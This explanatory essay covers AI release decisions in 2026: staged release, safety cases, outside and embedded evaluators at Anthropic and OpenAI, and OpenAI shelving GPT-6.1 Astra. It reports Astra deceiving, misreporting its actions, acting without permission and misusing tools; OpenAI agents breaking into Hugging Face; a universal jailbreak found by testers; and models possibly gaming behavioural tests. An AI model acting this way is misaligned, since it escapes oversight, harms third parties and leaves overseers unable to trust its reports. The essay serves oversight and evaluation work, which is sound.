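Staged release suits faults whose effects are small and reversible and fall mainly on people who agreed to take part. Letting a fault occur five times in order to find it is acceptable if each occurrence is a rude answer, but not if each is a death. Before releasing a system to anyone, developers must test it for lethal medical errors, help with making biological weapons and attacks on other people's computers, in conditions where a failure hurts nobody.

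A developer also cannot release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, in stages, because once they are public anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing the weights of its v3.2 model without reporting any safety tests. The article said the model was probably not dangerous, but that nobody could withdraw a dangerous one after its weights were released. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates widely, although its distributors withdrew it after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

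A system may be able to do harm before its public release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers therefore need thresholds for using a model internally as well as for releasing it.

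### The safety case and its critics

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every step. The developers of a delivery robot might claim that it is safe on dry pavements at walking pace. They would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the robot stops for pedestrians and that a collision at that speed would not injure anyone, and give the tests that support each. If the braking tests turn out to be faulty, a reader can see which claims lose their support, which a table of scores would not show. British regulators have long required safety cases in hazardous industries, including nuclear power and offshore oil.

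The method failed badly with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case completed the year before should have identified the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and the contractor, BAE Systems, handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open.

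In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She would rather they asked how the system could cause harm, starting while the design can still change. In the debating experiments, people who had prepared one side of a motion came to believe it, which supports her concern. She also complained that most papers on safety cases explain how to write them and few examine whether they work.

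Defenders reply that a good safety case should record the reasons for doubting it and answer them. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed a version of this at Carnegie Mellon University, in which confidence grows only as the authors eliminate doubts. For the delivery robot, one doubt might be that its sensors cannot detect a child in a dark coat at dusk. The authors must either answer this doubt with evidence or record it as unanswered. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents and the name "risk case".

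This reply meets Leveson's objection only if the list of doubts is good. A team that believes in its robot will think most easily of doubts it can answer, so people with no stake in the release should add to the list. OpenAI has begun to try something similar with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo is testing four claims about subversion, meaning a model working covertly against its developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute this claim, so a thorough search for one could be a severe test.

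Safety cases for AI also rest on weaker evidence than those for aircraft. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish models' scores on behavioural tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support.

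### What outside evaluators need

Outsiders can help only if they have access to the system people will use and enough time to test it. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting the model to answer forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version. The institute therefore could not say whether the safeguards were sound when OpenAI released the model.

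METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its capability tests. It drafted a summary of its findings, which Anthropic could then edit, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all this at the top of the summary and called the evaluation preliminary.

METR also takes no payment for such work and relies on donations, though it accepts free access and computing credit from the companies. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it admits that this need affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators disclose this much. But because the companies choose who evaluates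 them, an evaluator that might lose its access next year has a reason to avoid offending them.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that month. By December both companies had started, though on quite different terms.

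| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people with office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, announced in October | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve it |
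| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that staff are encouraged to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. The terms came after some bargaining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both laboratories had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

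OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of models' behaviour. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Critics say these terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. The team can publish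 information learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though the team can say when OpenAI has refused. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

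The critics are right about Altman's promise, though OpenAI's evaluators can now study training records that outsiders seldom saw before. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own promise, but so far with only one organisation.

#### Conclusions without the evidence

Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily let the public check their conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR studied private data and interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

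Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was studying. (The project began before the September promises and is separate from them.) Better contracts will not remove this conflict, because while the methods are unsettled, outsiders need the evidence to judge METR's reasoning, and rivals could use some of it too. For now, readers have to trust METR, which did at least list what it could not discuss.

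#### Promises and legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November programme supports that pledge. The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave without legal penalty.

Illinois's SB 315, one of several state bills that Anthropic backed, includes an audit requirement for AI developers. A legal requirement is harder to abandon than a pledge, but an audit alone does not allow anyone outside a company to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified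 outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this to the FAA's inspection of aircraft.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model had not met the company's standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and in telling users what it had done.

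Most of the detail comes from the Journal's report, which other outlets summarised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. Neither account gives the number of tests, the failure rates or the threshold that Astra missed, so readers cannot tell whether it failed narrowly or badly, or whether OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand.

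Jain also said that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task got hard, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The persistence that would most impress an audience at a demonstration may therefore have been closely connected with the fault.

The decision counts in OpenAI's favour. The company gave up a planned product a day before its annual developer conference, so people inside it evidently can stop a release. As with a machine, one success shows capability, but reliability depends on how often the process stops the releases it should.

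One case is weak evidence of whether a release process is sound. Suppose a sound process stops 90% of unfit models and a weak one stops 30%. Someone who began with even odds should be 75% confident that the process is sound after seeing it stop one unfit model. But if this model's faults were so obvious that even a weak process had an 80% chance of stopping it, the figure is only 53%. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and may have been stricter than usual. In November California sued the company, alleging that its culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that claim yet. A fair assessment would need the thresholds and results for every model OpenAI considered releasing, including those it released and later regretted.

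### The cost of waiting

Stopping a release also has victims when the system is a good one. A program that detects eye disease saves nobody's sight while it waits for approval. A further trial is worth its delay, on average, if

chance of a serious fault × chance that the trial finds it × harm avoided > benefit lost by waiting

Suppose the program would save the sight of ten people a month, so 30 people would lose their sight if the clinics delayed using it for a three-month trial. There is a 20% chance of a serious fault that would blind 300 people before anyone noticed, and the trial would find it 80% of the time. The trial would then prevent 48 people from being blinded by the fault, on average, which is more than 30, so it is worth running. If the fault would blind only 100 people, the trial would prevent 16 cases on average, and the clinics should start using the program now.

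The answer depends heavily on the estimated chance of a serious fault, which usually comes from the developers. If they put it at 5% when it is really 20%, the trial seems to save only 12 people and not to be worth the wait. Recorded forecasts from earlier releases would show whether their estimates tend to be too low. The developers also have more reason than the public to avoid a delay, because they lose sales during it, while much of the harm from a fault falls on other people.

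In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, partly because the cars would keep improving. But Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were 10% safer at the start. Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculations imply that a regulator could not confirm this before the cars were introduced.

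Staged release eases this dilemma because the first passengers or patients benefit while the developer gathers evidence. It would suit the eye program if specialists checked the early results, since a mistake would then do little harm. Staged release is not an option for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so its developer has to delay the benefits until tests have dealt with that risk.
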